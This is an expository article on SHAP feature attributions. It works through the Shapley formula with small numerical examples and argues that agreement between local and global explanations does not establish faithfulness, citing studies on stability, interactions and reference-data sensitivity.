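# SHAP's local and global explanations: when they agree, and why agreement does not show faithfulness

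## How SHAP explains one prediction and a whole model

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for explaining the output of machine-learning models. It takes the difference between a single prediction and the model's average prediction, and splits that difference among the input features, which are the pieces of information the model receives, such as a patient's age or the floor area of a flat. The rule for splitting it comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP* (Molnar, 2023) lists applications as varied as COVID-19 mortality and the price of gold.

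A local explanation accounts for a model's prediction for one input, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over a whole dataset or population. *Explainable AI needs formalization* illustrates the difference with medical data: a global method gives age one constant importance score, while a local method gives age a separate score for each patient. SHAP provides both kinds of explanation and builds the global one from the local ones. Its advocates consider this shared basis an advantage. An explanation is faithful if it is accurate about the model's input-output behaviour or about its internal computation. Whether the shared basis also makes SHAP's explanations faithful is a separate question, which depends on exactly what its scores are.

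A SHAP-style local explanation divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. In an example of Molnar's, a model predicts a price of €300,000 for a flat, and its average prediction is €310,000. The explanation might attribute €30,000 to a nearby park, €10,000 to the floor area, nothing to the second-floor location and −€50,000 to a ban on cats. These amounts are the features' SHAP values, and they add up to the difference of −€10,000.

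### Features as players

Shapley studied games in which players cooperate and then split the proceeds. Any group of players is a coalition, and each coalition has some worth. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Molnar illustrates the idea with a taxi that Alice, Bob and Charlie share home for 51 dollars. Alone, Alice would have paid 15, Bob 25 because he insists on a luxury car, and Charlie 38. Alice and Bob live at the same address and would have paid 25 together, so Alice adds 15 dollars to the fare if the taxi is empty and nothing if Bob is in it. She adds 3 dollars if only Charlie is there, and nothing if both men are. Her share is the average of what she adds across the six possible orders in which the three could get in one at a time. She gets in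 first in two of the orders, second after Bob in one, second after Charlie in one, and last in two, which gives (15 + 15 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 5.50 dollars. Calculated the same way, Bob's share is 15.50 and Charlie's is 30, and the three shares add up to 51.

In SHAP the features are the players, and what they split is the prediction's distance from the average. A coalition is a set of features with known values. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

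$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $d$ is the number of features in it. The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that leaves out feature $i$, including the empty one, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is defined as 1. The value function $v$ gives the worth of each coalition, so the square bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins $S$, called its marginal contribution. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ when the features arrive in random order. The formula is the same calculation as in the taxi example, except that it groups together the orders that place the same features before $i$.

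### Filling in the unknown features

The taxi company can quote a fare for any group of passengers. A model usually has no such answer for a group of features, since it needs a value in every input slot and cannot run on a park and a floor number alone. The value function is the rule that says what the model "predicts" when only some of the features are known. SHAP's rule keeps the known features at their actual values, draws values for the unknown ones from a reference distribution, runs the model on each completed input and averages the results:

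$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ is the set of known values, $X_{\bar S}$ is the set of random values that fill in the remaining features, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. The value $v$ is the average prediction when no features are known and the prediction itself when all of them are.

Researchers disagree about the right reference distribution. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, treated all values of a feature as equally likely. Later work mostly draws values from the data, but researchers dispute how to do so. Marginal SHAP draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the known ones. Sarpong and Commey consider the value function often the most consequential modelling choice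 in the approach. The two rules are equivalent when the features are statistically independent, so a first example can avoid the dispute by using independent features.

### A worked example

Take a model with two inputs, each either 0 or 1:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+x_2$$

Suppose each input is an independent fair coin flip. Each input then averages one half, and the mean prediction is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. For the input (1, 0) the model predicts 3, so SHAP divides a difference of 1 between the two inputs, which have four possible coalitions.

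| Known features | Calculation | Value of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 | 2 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 3 × 1 + 0.5 | 3.5 |
| $x_2 = 0$ | 3 × 0.5 + 0 | 1.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ | 3 × 1 + 0 | 3 |

Two features can be added in two orders, each with weight one half. Adding $x_1$ first raises the expected prediction from 2 to 3.5, a contribution of 1.5, and adding $x_2$ then lowers it to 3, a contribution of −0.5. Adding $x_2$ first lowers the expected prediction from 2 to 1.5, and adding $x_1$ then raises it to 3. Each feature's contribution is the same in both orders, so the SHAP values are 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$.

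$x_2$ gets a negative value, even though its coefficient is positive and it adds zero to the sum, because SHAP compares with the average. Here $x_2$ is 0, and its average is 0.5. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that named SHAP, gives a shortcut for linear models with independent features: the SHAP value is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. That gives 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 for $x_1$ and 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.5 for $x_2$, as before. The shortcut also shows how SHAP values depend on the reference distribution. If $x_1$ were 1 in nine cases out of ten, its SHAP value at the same input would drop to 3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3, with no change in the model.

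The order of arrival made no difference because this model adds up its inputs. For most models the order does matter, so the formula includes every coalition. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show this with the logical function OR, which returns 1 if at least one of two bits is 1. At the input (1, 1), hiding either bit alone leaves the output at 1, so a method that hides one feature at a time would give neither bit any credit. The formula also includes the case where both bits are hidden and the expected output is 3/4. Whichever bit arrives first raises the expected output to 1 and gets a credit of 1/4, and the second gets nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each bit gets 1/8.

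### What the formula guarantees

In both examples the SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the mean prediction: 1.5 − 0.5 = 3 − 2 for the linear model, and 1/8 + 1/8 = 1 − 3/4 for OR. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and game theorists call it efficiency. In symbols,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

where $x$ is the input under explanation and $X$ a random input from the reference distribution. The proof takes a line. In any one order of arrival the contributions are successive steps from the mean prediction to the actual one, so they add up to the whole distance, and an average over orders does too. Nothing in this argument depends on how the value function treats the coalitions in between, so local accuracy fixes the total and leaves the division open.

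Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing the total makes the shares add up to it, gives equal shares to interchangeable players, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and, for two games played together, gives each player the sum of their shares in the two. Because of the last condition, when a random forest averages the outputs of its decision trees, a feature's SHAP value for the forest is the average of its SHAP values for the trees. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list of axioms, which includes a consistency axiom about how a feature's value may move when the model changes. All these results take the value function as given, so they don't establish which one to use.

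Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, identifies two errors in the 2017 paper. First, the paper's general formula, as printed, violates local accuracy because it sums over coalitions that contain the feature but uses weights meant for coalitions without it. In one of the thesis's test cases, the shares add up to 1 instead of 2. Second, Lundberg and Lee argue that symmetry, the equal treatment of interchangeable features, follows from their other conditions, but van Batenburg constructs a rule that meets those conditions and still gives 2 to one feature and 1 to another that is interchangeable with it. Neither error affects the formula given above, provided that symmetry is included as a condition.

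### From one prediction to the whole model

To explain a whole model, SHAP repeats the calculation for every input in a dataset, which produces a table with one row per input and one column per feature. The linear example has four equally likely inputs, so its complete table has four rows.

| Input | Prediction | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
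| (0, 1) | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute value | | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The bottom row is the global SHAP importance of each feature. For feature $j$ and a dataset of $n$ inputs it is

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j^{(k)}\bigr|$$

where $\phi_j^{(k)}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ for the $k$-th input. The absolute value is essential, since a plain average of either column is zero. The importances keep the units of the prediction: on average $x_1$ accounts for a shift of 1.5 away from the mean, in one direction or the other. That the two importances stand in the same ratio as the coefficients, three to one, is partly luck, because both inputs happen to vary equally. The true outcomes appear nowhere in the formula either. Molnar's textbook chapter *SHAP* contrasts this with permutation importance, an older global measure that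 records how much a model's performance drops when one shuffles a feature's values. Global SHAP importance measures how strongly a feature moves the predictions, whether or not the predictions are any good.

Three standard plots use this table. The bar chart shows only the bottom row, with the features in order of importance. For the example, it would have a bar of length 1.5 above a bar of length 0.5. The summary plot shows every entry. Each feature has a horizontal strip with one dot per input. The dot's position gives the SHAP value, and its colour gives the feature's value. For $x_1$, the dots would sit at −1.5 in the colour for 0 and at 1.5 in the colour for 1, so the plot would show the direction of the effect, which the bar chart does not. The dependence plot shows a single column, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis.

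On real data, the second and third plots show much that the first cannot. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a model of mortality risk on 79 features of 14,407 people from a US health survey. In their summary plot, many medical measurements had long tails to the right, meaning that the measurement barely affected the predicted risk for most people but raised it sharply for a few. A bar chart shows such a feature only as a short bar. In their dependence plot for systolic blood pressure, the SHAP value of a 180 mmHg reading varied from person to person, because high blood pressure raised the model's predicted risk more for younger people than for older people. Vertical spread like this indicates an interaction, a part of the model's function that depends on several features jointly. The linear example has no interactions, so dots for the same feature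 value would coincide exactly in its dependence plots.

### Where the method came from

The mathematics behind SHAP was more than sixty years old when the method got its name. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes Shapley's 1953 proposal as a central solution concept of cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to the individual predictions of arbitrary classifiers in 2010. Their work attracted little notice, which Molnar suggests was partly because the field of explainable AI was still small, the estimation was slow, and they published no code. Lundberg and Lee, whose timing was better, showed in 2017 that six existing explanation methods shared one additive form, and they released a software package called shap. The tree explainer of Lundberg and colleagues, published in a journal in 2020, added a fast algorithm and the global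 plots.

The exact formula is slow to compute because it needs the worth of every coalition, and $d$ features form $2^d$ coalitions, more than a million for twenty features. Sampling methods average each feature's contribution over random orders of arrival. KernelSHAP, the method of the 2017 paper, evaluates a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the SHAP values. TreeSHAP works only for decision trees and ensembles of them, but it uses their branching structure to compute the values exactly for its chosen value function, and it is fast enough to do this for an entire dataset.

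## Three meanings of consistency, and the claim made for SHAP

Advocates of SHAP often cite consistency as a reason to build global explanations from local ones. The word has at least three meanings in writing about SHAP. It can refer to an axiom about how a feature's attribution responds when the model changes, to agreement between local and global explanations, or to stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or slightly alters the input. A method can have one of these properties and lack another, and none of them amounts to faithfulness.

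### The consistency axiom

The consistency axiom compares two models at the same input. Let $v$ be the value function for the first model and $v'$ the value function for the second. If feature $i$ adds at least as much to every coalition in the second model as in the first, its value must not be lower in the second:

$$v'(S\cup\{i\})-v'(S)\;\ge\;v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\ \text{ for all } S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi'_i\ge\phi_i$$

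SHAP values satisfy this because each one is an average of these contributions with positive weights. Game theorists call the property strong monotonicity. As van Batenburg explains, Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that has this property, gives interchangeable players equal shares and distributes the whole total.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) used the axiom to argue against an earlier method for decision trees, named Saabas after its inventor. A decision tree reaches a prediction by applying a series of tests to an input's features. The Saabas method follows the input's path through the tree and credits each change in the expected prediction to the feature just tested.

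In their example, two models predict a risk score from two symptoms, fever and cough. Model A predicts 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B does the same but adds 10 for anyone with a cough. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the mean predictions are 20 and 25. The tree for Model A splits on fever first, while the tree for Model B splits on cough first because cough matters more in that model.

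For a patient with both fever and cough, Model A's expected prediction rises from 20 to 40 once fever is known, then to 80 once cough is known. In Model B, cough comes first, and the expected prediction rises from 25 to 50 once cough is known, then to 90 once fever is known.

| Patient with both symptoms | Fever, Model A | Cough, Model A | Fever, Model B | Cough, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas value | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
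| SHAP value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Cough adds 5 more to every coalition in Model B than in Model A, yet its Saabas value drops from 40 to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. Fever contributes the same amounts in both models, so its SHAP value stays at 30, but its Saabas value doubles.

In their later paper on the tree explainer, Lundberg and colleagues attribute the Saabas method's inconsistency to its use of a single order of arrival, the one along the tree's path, whereas SHAP averages over all orders. They also prove that the two methods converge for an infinite collection of random, fully grown trees on yes-or-no features, because every order then occurs equally often. But using a single order is not enough to cause the inconsistency. Van Batenburg's asymmetric rule also uses one, and it satisfies the consistency axiom because its order is the same for every model. The Saabas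 method breaks the axiom because its order changes with the tree.

Consistency may be necessary for comparing features, as the 2018 paper claims, because without it a feature with a larger value may matter less, as fever does in Model B. But it isn't sufficient, since such comparisons also require symmetry, which van Batenburg's rule lacks. The consistency axiom also applies only when a change to the model raises a feature's contribution or leaves it the same in every coalition. If the change raises it in some coalitions and lowers it in others, the axiom allows the SHAP value to move either way.

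The axiom also does not directly cover global importance, because it concerns signed values at one input. For a patient with a fever but no cough, the SHAP value of cough is −30 in Model A and −35 in Model B. The global SHAP importance of cough rises from 20 in Model A to 25 in Model B because its positive and negative values both move away from zero, but the axiom does not guarantee that they will do so in general.

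### Agreement between local and global values

Local-global agreement concerns a single model. A global explanation has this property if it is computed from the local explanations, so that both use the same quantities. Global SHAP importance has it by definition, without relying on any theorem about Shapley values. Any method that gives each feature a number for each prediction can achieve the same agreement by averaging each feature's numbers across predictions.

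Molnar's textbook chapter *SHAP* lists this agreement among the method's strengths. Molnar writes that global interpretations are consistent with local ones because the Shapley values are their "atomic unit". The chapter contrasts this with a common mixture of methods. Someone who uses LIME for local explanations, and partial dependence plots and permutation importance for global ones, will "lack a common foundation". LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's outputs near that input, while a partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature takes different values.

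Lundberg and colleagues go further than Molnar. They write that combining many local explanations represents global structure "while retaining local faithfulness to the original model", and that this gives a more accurate picture of the model's behaviour. Their claim needs more support than Molnar's because it is about how both kinds of explanation relate to the model, rather than how they relate to each other.

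### Stability

Even with the model and the input fixed, a SHAP explanation can change from one run to the next, because most SHAP algorithms estimate the values from random samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* by explaining the same predictions repeatedly, each time drawing a new sample of 100 rows to fill in the unknown features. For one applicant whom a credit model confidently rejected, the first run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest.

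Such disagreement was widespread across the four datasets and five types of model tested. The usual measure, the distance between two sets of SHAP values, often understated it, because slight changes in the values can reorder the top features. Replacing the random rows with the centres of clusters in the data made the runs more alike, but the results could then differ sharply from the intended quantity, the SHAP values computed with the full training data. The experiment could not fully separate the effects of sampling rows and sampling coalitions, and its findings do not apply to exact TreeSHAP, which has no sampling error.

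Local and global explanations still agree perfectly within each run, because the global explanation is an average of the local explanations in that run's table. However, the features highlighted in the explanations may differ between runs.

Some studies also retrain the model, so a change in the ranking may reflect a real change in how the model uses the features. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared global SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of training runs. The sets of top five features had an average overlap of 0.80 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.38 for a small neural network, where 1 means identical sets. Over all 47 features, however, a linear model had the most stable ranking, because many unimportant features had nearly equal scores in the tree models and their order was mostly noise.

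When a model is retrained, a feature ranking may be unable to stay both stable and faithful. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. For example, if income and debt ratio carry similar information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another an equally good model that relies more on debt ratio. A ranking that puts the two features in the same order for both models is wrong about one of them. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Averaging over many models removes the instability but leaves some features tied.

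Another test is whether an explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define a reliability score of $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average distance between an explanation and those obtained after slight disturbances. They point out that a method that returns the same explanation for every input would score a perfect 1 and provide no insight. They consider stability necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. For input changes, it is doubtful that stability is even necessary, unless the model itself is smooth. If a tree predicts a much higher risk just above a blood pressure of 180 than just below it, a faithful explanation should change sharply there too.

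Other recent papers use "consistency" even more loosely. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, compared the SHAP values of different sentences that share a label, positive or negative. For the language model BERT, average similarity fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945 after they replaced some words with synonyms. This is a weak test, because two sentences can be labelled positive because of different words, and faithful explanations of them would then differ. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, count explanations as consistent if they fit financial knowledge. For example, "strong" should get a positive value in a statement about earnings. This is a reasonable check on a good model, but if a model has learned something false, a faithful explanation of it should fail the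 check.

### From agreement to faithfulness

The step from local-global agreement to a faithful global explanation rests on an argument that can be set out in four lines:

1. The SHAP values for each input describe the model's prediction for that input.
2. The global summary consists of averages of those values.
3. The global summary therefore agrees with the local explanations.
4. The global summary is therefore faithful to the model.

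Molnar's claim stops at line 3. Lines 2 and 3 are true by construction, so any problem is in line 1 or in the inference to line 4.

"Describe" in line 1 can mean two things. On a weak reading, the values add up to the difference between the prediction and the mean, which local accuracy guarantees. On a strong reading, each value correctly represents what its feature does in the model. Line 4 follows only from the strong reading, and even then only if averaging preserves whatever the global explanation is supposed to show. The argument therefore needs the extra premise that the local values are faithful, either to the model's input-output function or to its internal computation. Agreement does not support this premise, because it only ensures that the summary reflects whatever the local values contain, including their errors.

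Those errors need not cancel. Suppose a model ignores some feature, but sampling gives it small random SHAP values with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. These values would cancel in a plain average, but global importance averages their absolute values. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the feature ends up with an importance of about 0.08. The local and global explanations agree exactly, yet both assign importance to a feature that has no effect.

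When Lundberg and colleagues say that global explanations "retain" local faithfulness, they assume that the local values are faithful. They argue for this assumption separately, with the axioms, a benchmark of 21 metrics and a comparison with people's judgements in 12 simple scenarios. That evidence, strong or weak, has to support the assumption without help from the agreement between local and global explanations.

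### A method that gives every feature an equal share

A deliberately bad method makes the gap easier to see. It takes the difference between a prediction and the mean prediction and divides it equally among all $d$ features:

$$\psi_i=\frac{f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{d}$$

The inputs to the earlier model, $3x_1+x_2$, are independent coin flips. If the model also receives a third coin flip, $x_3$, but does not use it, the mean prediction is still 2.

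| $x_1, x_2$ | Prediction minus mean | Equal share of each feature | SHAP values of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −2 | −2/3 | −1.5, −0.5, 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | −1/3 | −1.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.5, −0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 1.5 | 1/2 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 |

The equal shares add up to the right total in every row. Their global averages come from the local values, in the same unit and with the same baseline, so the local and global explanations agree perfectly. All three features get a global importance of one half, including the one that the model ignores. The shares are also stable, since they move only as much as the predictions do, and a retrained model with similar predictions will have similar shares. But equal shares don't show which features the model uses. A dependence plot for $x_1$ would still slope upwards, but so would a plot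 of the raw predictions against $x_1$.

SHAP's axioms rule out equal shares. Equal shares satisfy three of the four Shapley axioms in Chen and Guo's list: they add up to the total, they treat interchangeable features alike, and the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each model. They break the fourth, the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that never adds anything. They also break the consistency axiom. If the model changes to $4x_1-3x_2$, then $x_1$ contributes more to every coalition at the input (1, 1), but its equal share falls from 2/3 to 1/6 because the total falls. These are good reasons to prefer SHAP to equal shares, but local-global agreement is not one, because both methods have it.

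The Saabas method is a less artificial example of the same point, because people have used it on real models. Its values also add up correctly and can be averaged. In Model B, the Saabas value of cough is 25 or −25 for every patient, so its mean absolute value is 25. The Saabas value of fever is 40 or −40 for patients with a cough and zero for the rest, so its mean absolute value is 20. These means equal the global SHAP importances of the two features. The two methods would therefore produce identical bar charts, and each chart would fully agree with its method's local values, even though the methods rank the features in opposite orders for the patient with both symptoms.

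### What a common basis does provide

Molnar's complaint about mixed methods is still fair. For the model $3x_1+x_2$, a local linear fit would give $x_2$ a slope of +1 everywhere, but the SHAP value of $x_2$ at the input (1, 0) is −0.5, because SHAP compares with the average. Someone who saw the slope in one report and the SHAP value in another might think they contradict each other.

Permutation importance can disagree with local explanations even more. Suppose the true outcomes are unrelated to either input. Shuffling $x_1$ would then not reduce the model's accuracy on average, so the permutation importance of $x_1$ would be zero. Yet in every local explanation, $x_1$ would still shift the prediction by 1.5, up or down. Both results are correct, because permutation importance measures the effect on accuracy and the local explanation measures the effect on the prediction. This particular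 conflict cannot arise if the local and global explanations both use SHAP values of the prediction.

*SHAP* notes that because all SHAP values of a prediction are in the unit of that prediction, one can also group inputs by the similarity of their explanations without first rescaling features measured in different units, such as metres and years. Additive shares can also reveal problems that are hidden in the total. Lundberg and colleagues applied SHAP to the error, instead of the prediction, of a model that estimates how long hospital procedures take. When they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms, the problem was not visible in the overall error, but the share of the error credited to one of the rooms changed clearly.

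These benefits depend on three conditions. Both explanations must use the same value function, the same reference data and the same output scale.

The value function can change unintentionally. According to *SHAP*, the shap package originally used a version of TreeSHAP that resembles conditional SHAP and later switched to marginal SHAP. A team that compares a new local explanation with a bar chart from an old report may therefore be comparing solutions to two different games, even if the model is the same.

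The choice of reference data matters for a similar reason. Hwang and colleagues point out that different reference distributions define different value functions, and so different target values. A bank might explain one applicant's rejection by comparing that applicant with approved applicants, and explain its model as a whole using all applicants as the reference. Both sets of numbers would be SHAP values, but the global importance would not be an average of local explanations like the one the applicant received.

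The output scale is easiest to overlook in models that predict probabilities. Many of these models first calculate log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, and analysts may explain either the log-odds or the probability. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 50 to 88 percent, but raising them from 2 to 4 raises it only from 88 to 98 percent. A feature can therefore make the same contribution for two people in log-odds and very different contributions in probability, so local values on the probability scale may not agree with a global chart in log-odds.

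## What a single SHAP value contains

A marginal SHAP value combines the feature's own effect with shares of its joint effects with other features, and its size depends partly on the model's outputs far from the input. It is therefore not "local" in the sense of describing the model near one input, as a slope describes a curve near one point.

### Main effects and shares of interactions

Any model can be written as a sum of parts, some of which depend on one feature and others on several features jointly:

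$$f(x)=m_0+\sum_i m_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}m_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

There are many ways to split a function like this, and Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, found the split that matches marginal SHAP. In their version $m_0$ is the average prediction. To get the main effect $m_i$, one holds feature $i$ at its value, averages the predictions over all the other features, and subtracts $m_0$. To get the two-way interaction $m_{ij}$, one holds both features at their values, averages over the rest, and subtracts $m_0$ and the two main effects. Larger interactions follow the same pattern. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

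$$\phi_i=m_i+\frac12\sum_j m_{ij}+\frac13\sum_{j<k}m_{ijk}+\dots+\frac1d\,m_{1\ldots d}$$

where each sum runs over the other features. The fractions come from the random order of arrival. With this split, the value of a coalition is the sum of all the parts whose features are all known. The interaction $m_{ij}$ therefore enters only when the second of its two features arrives, and that feature gets full credit for it. Each of the two arrives second in half of the orders, so each gets half. In a three-way interaction, each feature is the last of the three to arrive in a third of the orders.

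*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) derives the same formula for a wider range of value functions, including the one for conditional SHAP. The fractions stay the same, but the value function determines what counts as a main effect or an interaction.

Hiabu and colleagues illustrate this mixture of main effect and interaction with the function $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3. If $x_1$ is 1, its main effect is 0.4 whatever the value of $x_2$. If $x_2$ is also 1, half of the interaction is 1.3, which gives $x_1$ a SHAP value of 1.7. If $x_2$ is −0.7, half of the interaction is −0.4, which cancels the main effect and gives a SHAP value of zero. The SHAP value alone doesn't show how much of it is main effect.

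Hiabu and colleagues trained a model on real data to predict bicycle rentals from the time, the weather and other features. Whether it was a working day had no main effect on the predictions, but it interacted strongly with the hour. On working days the model predicted more rentals in the morning and fewer around noon and at night. The SHAP value of "working day" for a Tuesday at 8 a.m. therefore consists of shares of its interactions with other features. The formula splits the joint effect of "working day" and the hour equally between them, although neither feature produces half of that effect by itself.

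A partial dependence plot also shows the main effect, apart from a constant. The vertical distance between a dot in a SHAP dependence plot and the partial dependence curve, once both have the same baseline, is the feature's share of the interactions at that input. If a model has no interactions, the distance is zero and the SHAP value equals the main effect. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal SHAP recovers such additive models even if their features are strongly correlated. When they ran KernelSHAP on an additive model trained on travel data, the estimated values for one feature lay almost exactly on that feature's curve in the model. The curve was a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so a local slope would have missed the effect that SHAP captured.

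For models with interactions, Bordt and von Luxburg propose explanations that separately list the interactions among up to a chosen number of features. Ordinary SHAP values are the simplest of these explanations, and the most detailed is the whole decomposition, which can be very long. Ten features have 1,023 possible main effects and interactions, and a random forest that predicted people's incomes relied on interactions among many features at once. Sampling error also makes such interactions hard to estimate. On artificial test functions, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but a precise estimate of a seven-way interaction would have taken prohibitively many samples.

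The full decomposition connects local and global explanations more closely than averaging does. The main effect of an 8 a.m. hour is the same for every row with that hour, and the joint effect of 8 a.m. and a working day is the same for every row with both. Each prediction is a sum of values from one fixed set of functions. A feature's SHAP value is not a fixed function of that feature alone, because it also changes with the values of the other features.

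### A product and a sum with the same explanation

Two small models show how much the mixture can hide. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1, and let

$$f=x_1x_2,\qquad g=\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}$$

Both models have a mean prediction of 0. $f$ has no main effects, because knowing one feature alone leaves the expected prediction at 0. Each feature's SHAP value is therefore half of the interaction, $x_1x_2/2$. $g$ has no interaction, so each feature's SHAP value is its main effect, $x_1/2$ or $x_2/2$.

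| Input | Prediction of $f$ | SHAP values for $f$ | Prediction of $g$ | SHAP values for $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Mean absolute value | | 0.5, 0.5 | | 0.5, 0.5 |

At (1, 1), the two models make the same prediction and have the same SHAP values. Their global SHAP importances are also identical. Someone comparing the local explanation at (1, 1) with the global bar chart would find perfect agreement for both models but could not tell the product from the sum.

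The models still respond differently to changes. Starting from (1, 1), flipping $x_1$ to −1 lowers $f$ by 2 and $g$ by 1. Flipping both features leaves $f$ unchanged and lowers $g$ by 2. To lower the prediction as far as possible, someone should flip one feature in the first model and both in the second, but the explanation is (0.5, 0.5) for both models, so it can't be used to decide between these choices.

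The partial dependence plot of $f$ on $x_1$ is flat at zero, since the average of $x_1x_2$ over $x_2$ is zero for either value of $x_1$. The plot for $g$ rises from −0.5 to 0.5. The flat plot could also mislead someone into concluding that $f$ ignores $x_1$.

SHAP values do distinguish the models at other inputs. At (1, −1) they are (−0.5, −0.5) for $f$ and (0.5, −0.5) for $g$. In a dependence plot of $x_1$ over all four inputs, the dots for $g$ would lie on a rising line, while $f$ would have dots at both −0.5 and 0.5 for each value of $x_1$. The difference is therefore visible in the full table, but not in the row for (1, 1) or the bar chart. Bordt and von Luxburg argue more generally that one cannot tell from individual SHAP values whether a model consists of main effects or of complicated interactions.

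### Data far from the input

With two features, the SHAP value of $x_1$ has only a few ingredients:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x_1,X_2)]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(f(x_1,x_2)-\mathbb{E}[f(X_1,x_2)]\bigr)$$

Suppose the features are age and income, and the input is a 40-year-old who earns €30,000. The formula uses the model's predictions for 40-year-olds with every income in the reference data, and for people of every age who earn €30,000. It also uses the overall mean prediction. If the reference data include an income of €1 million, the prediction for a 40-year-old who earns that much counts directly. The prediction for a 41-year-old who earns €31,000, who is much closer to the input, counts only through the overall mean, where it has no more weight than the prediction for any equally common applicant.

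A change in the model far from the case being explained can therefore alter the explanation. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VARSHAP* with artificial data on three groups of patients, 1,000 in group A and 5,000 each in groups B and C. In the first dataset, the outcome for every patient was the first measurement plus 0.2 times the second. In the second dataset, groups A and B kept this rule, but in group C the second measurement mattered only through a small interaction with the first. The researchers then explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where the relationship between measurements and outcome was the same in both datasets.

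In the first dataset, SHAP gave both measurements positive values. In the second, the first measurement's SHAP value was higher and the second's was negative. The neural networks trained on the two datasets might have behaved slightly differently for inputs close to the patient's, so Gajewski and colleagues repeated the test with programs that applied the rules exactly. The pattern was much the same, so training error was not the main cause. LIME's explanations changed far less between the datasets.

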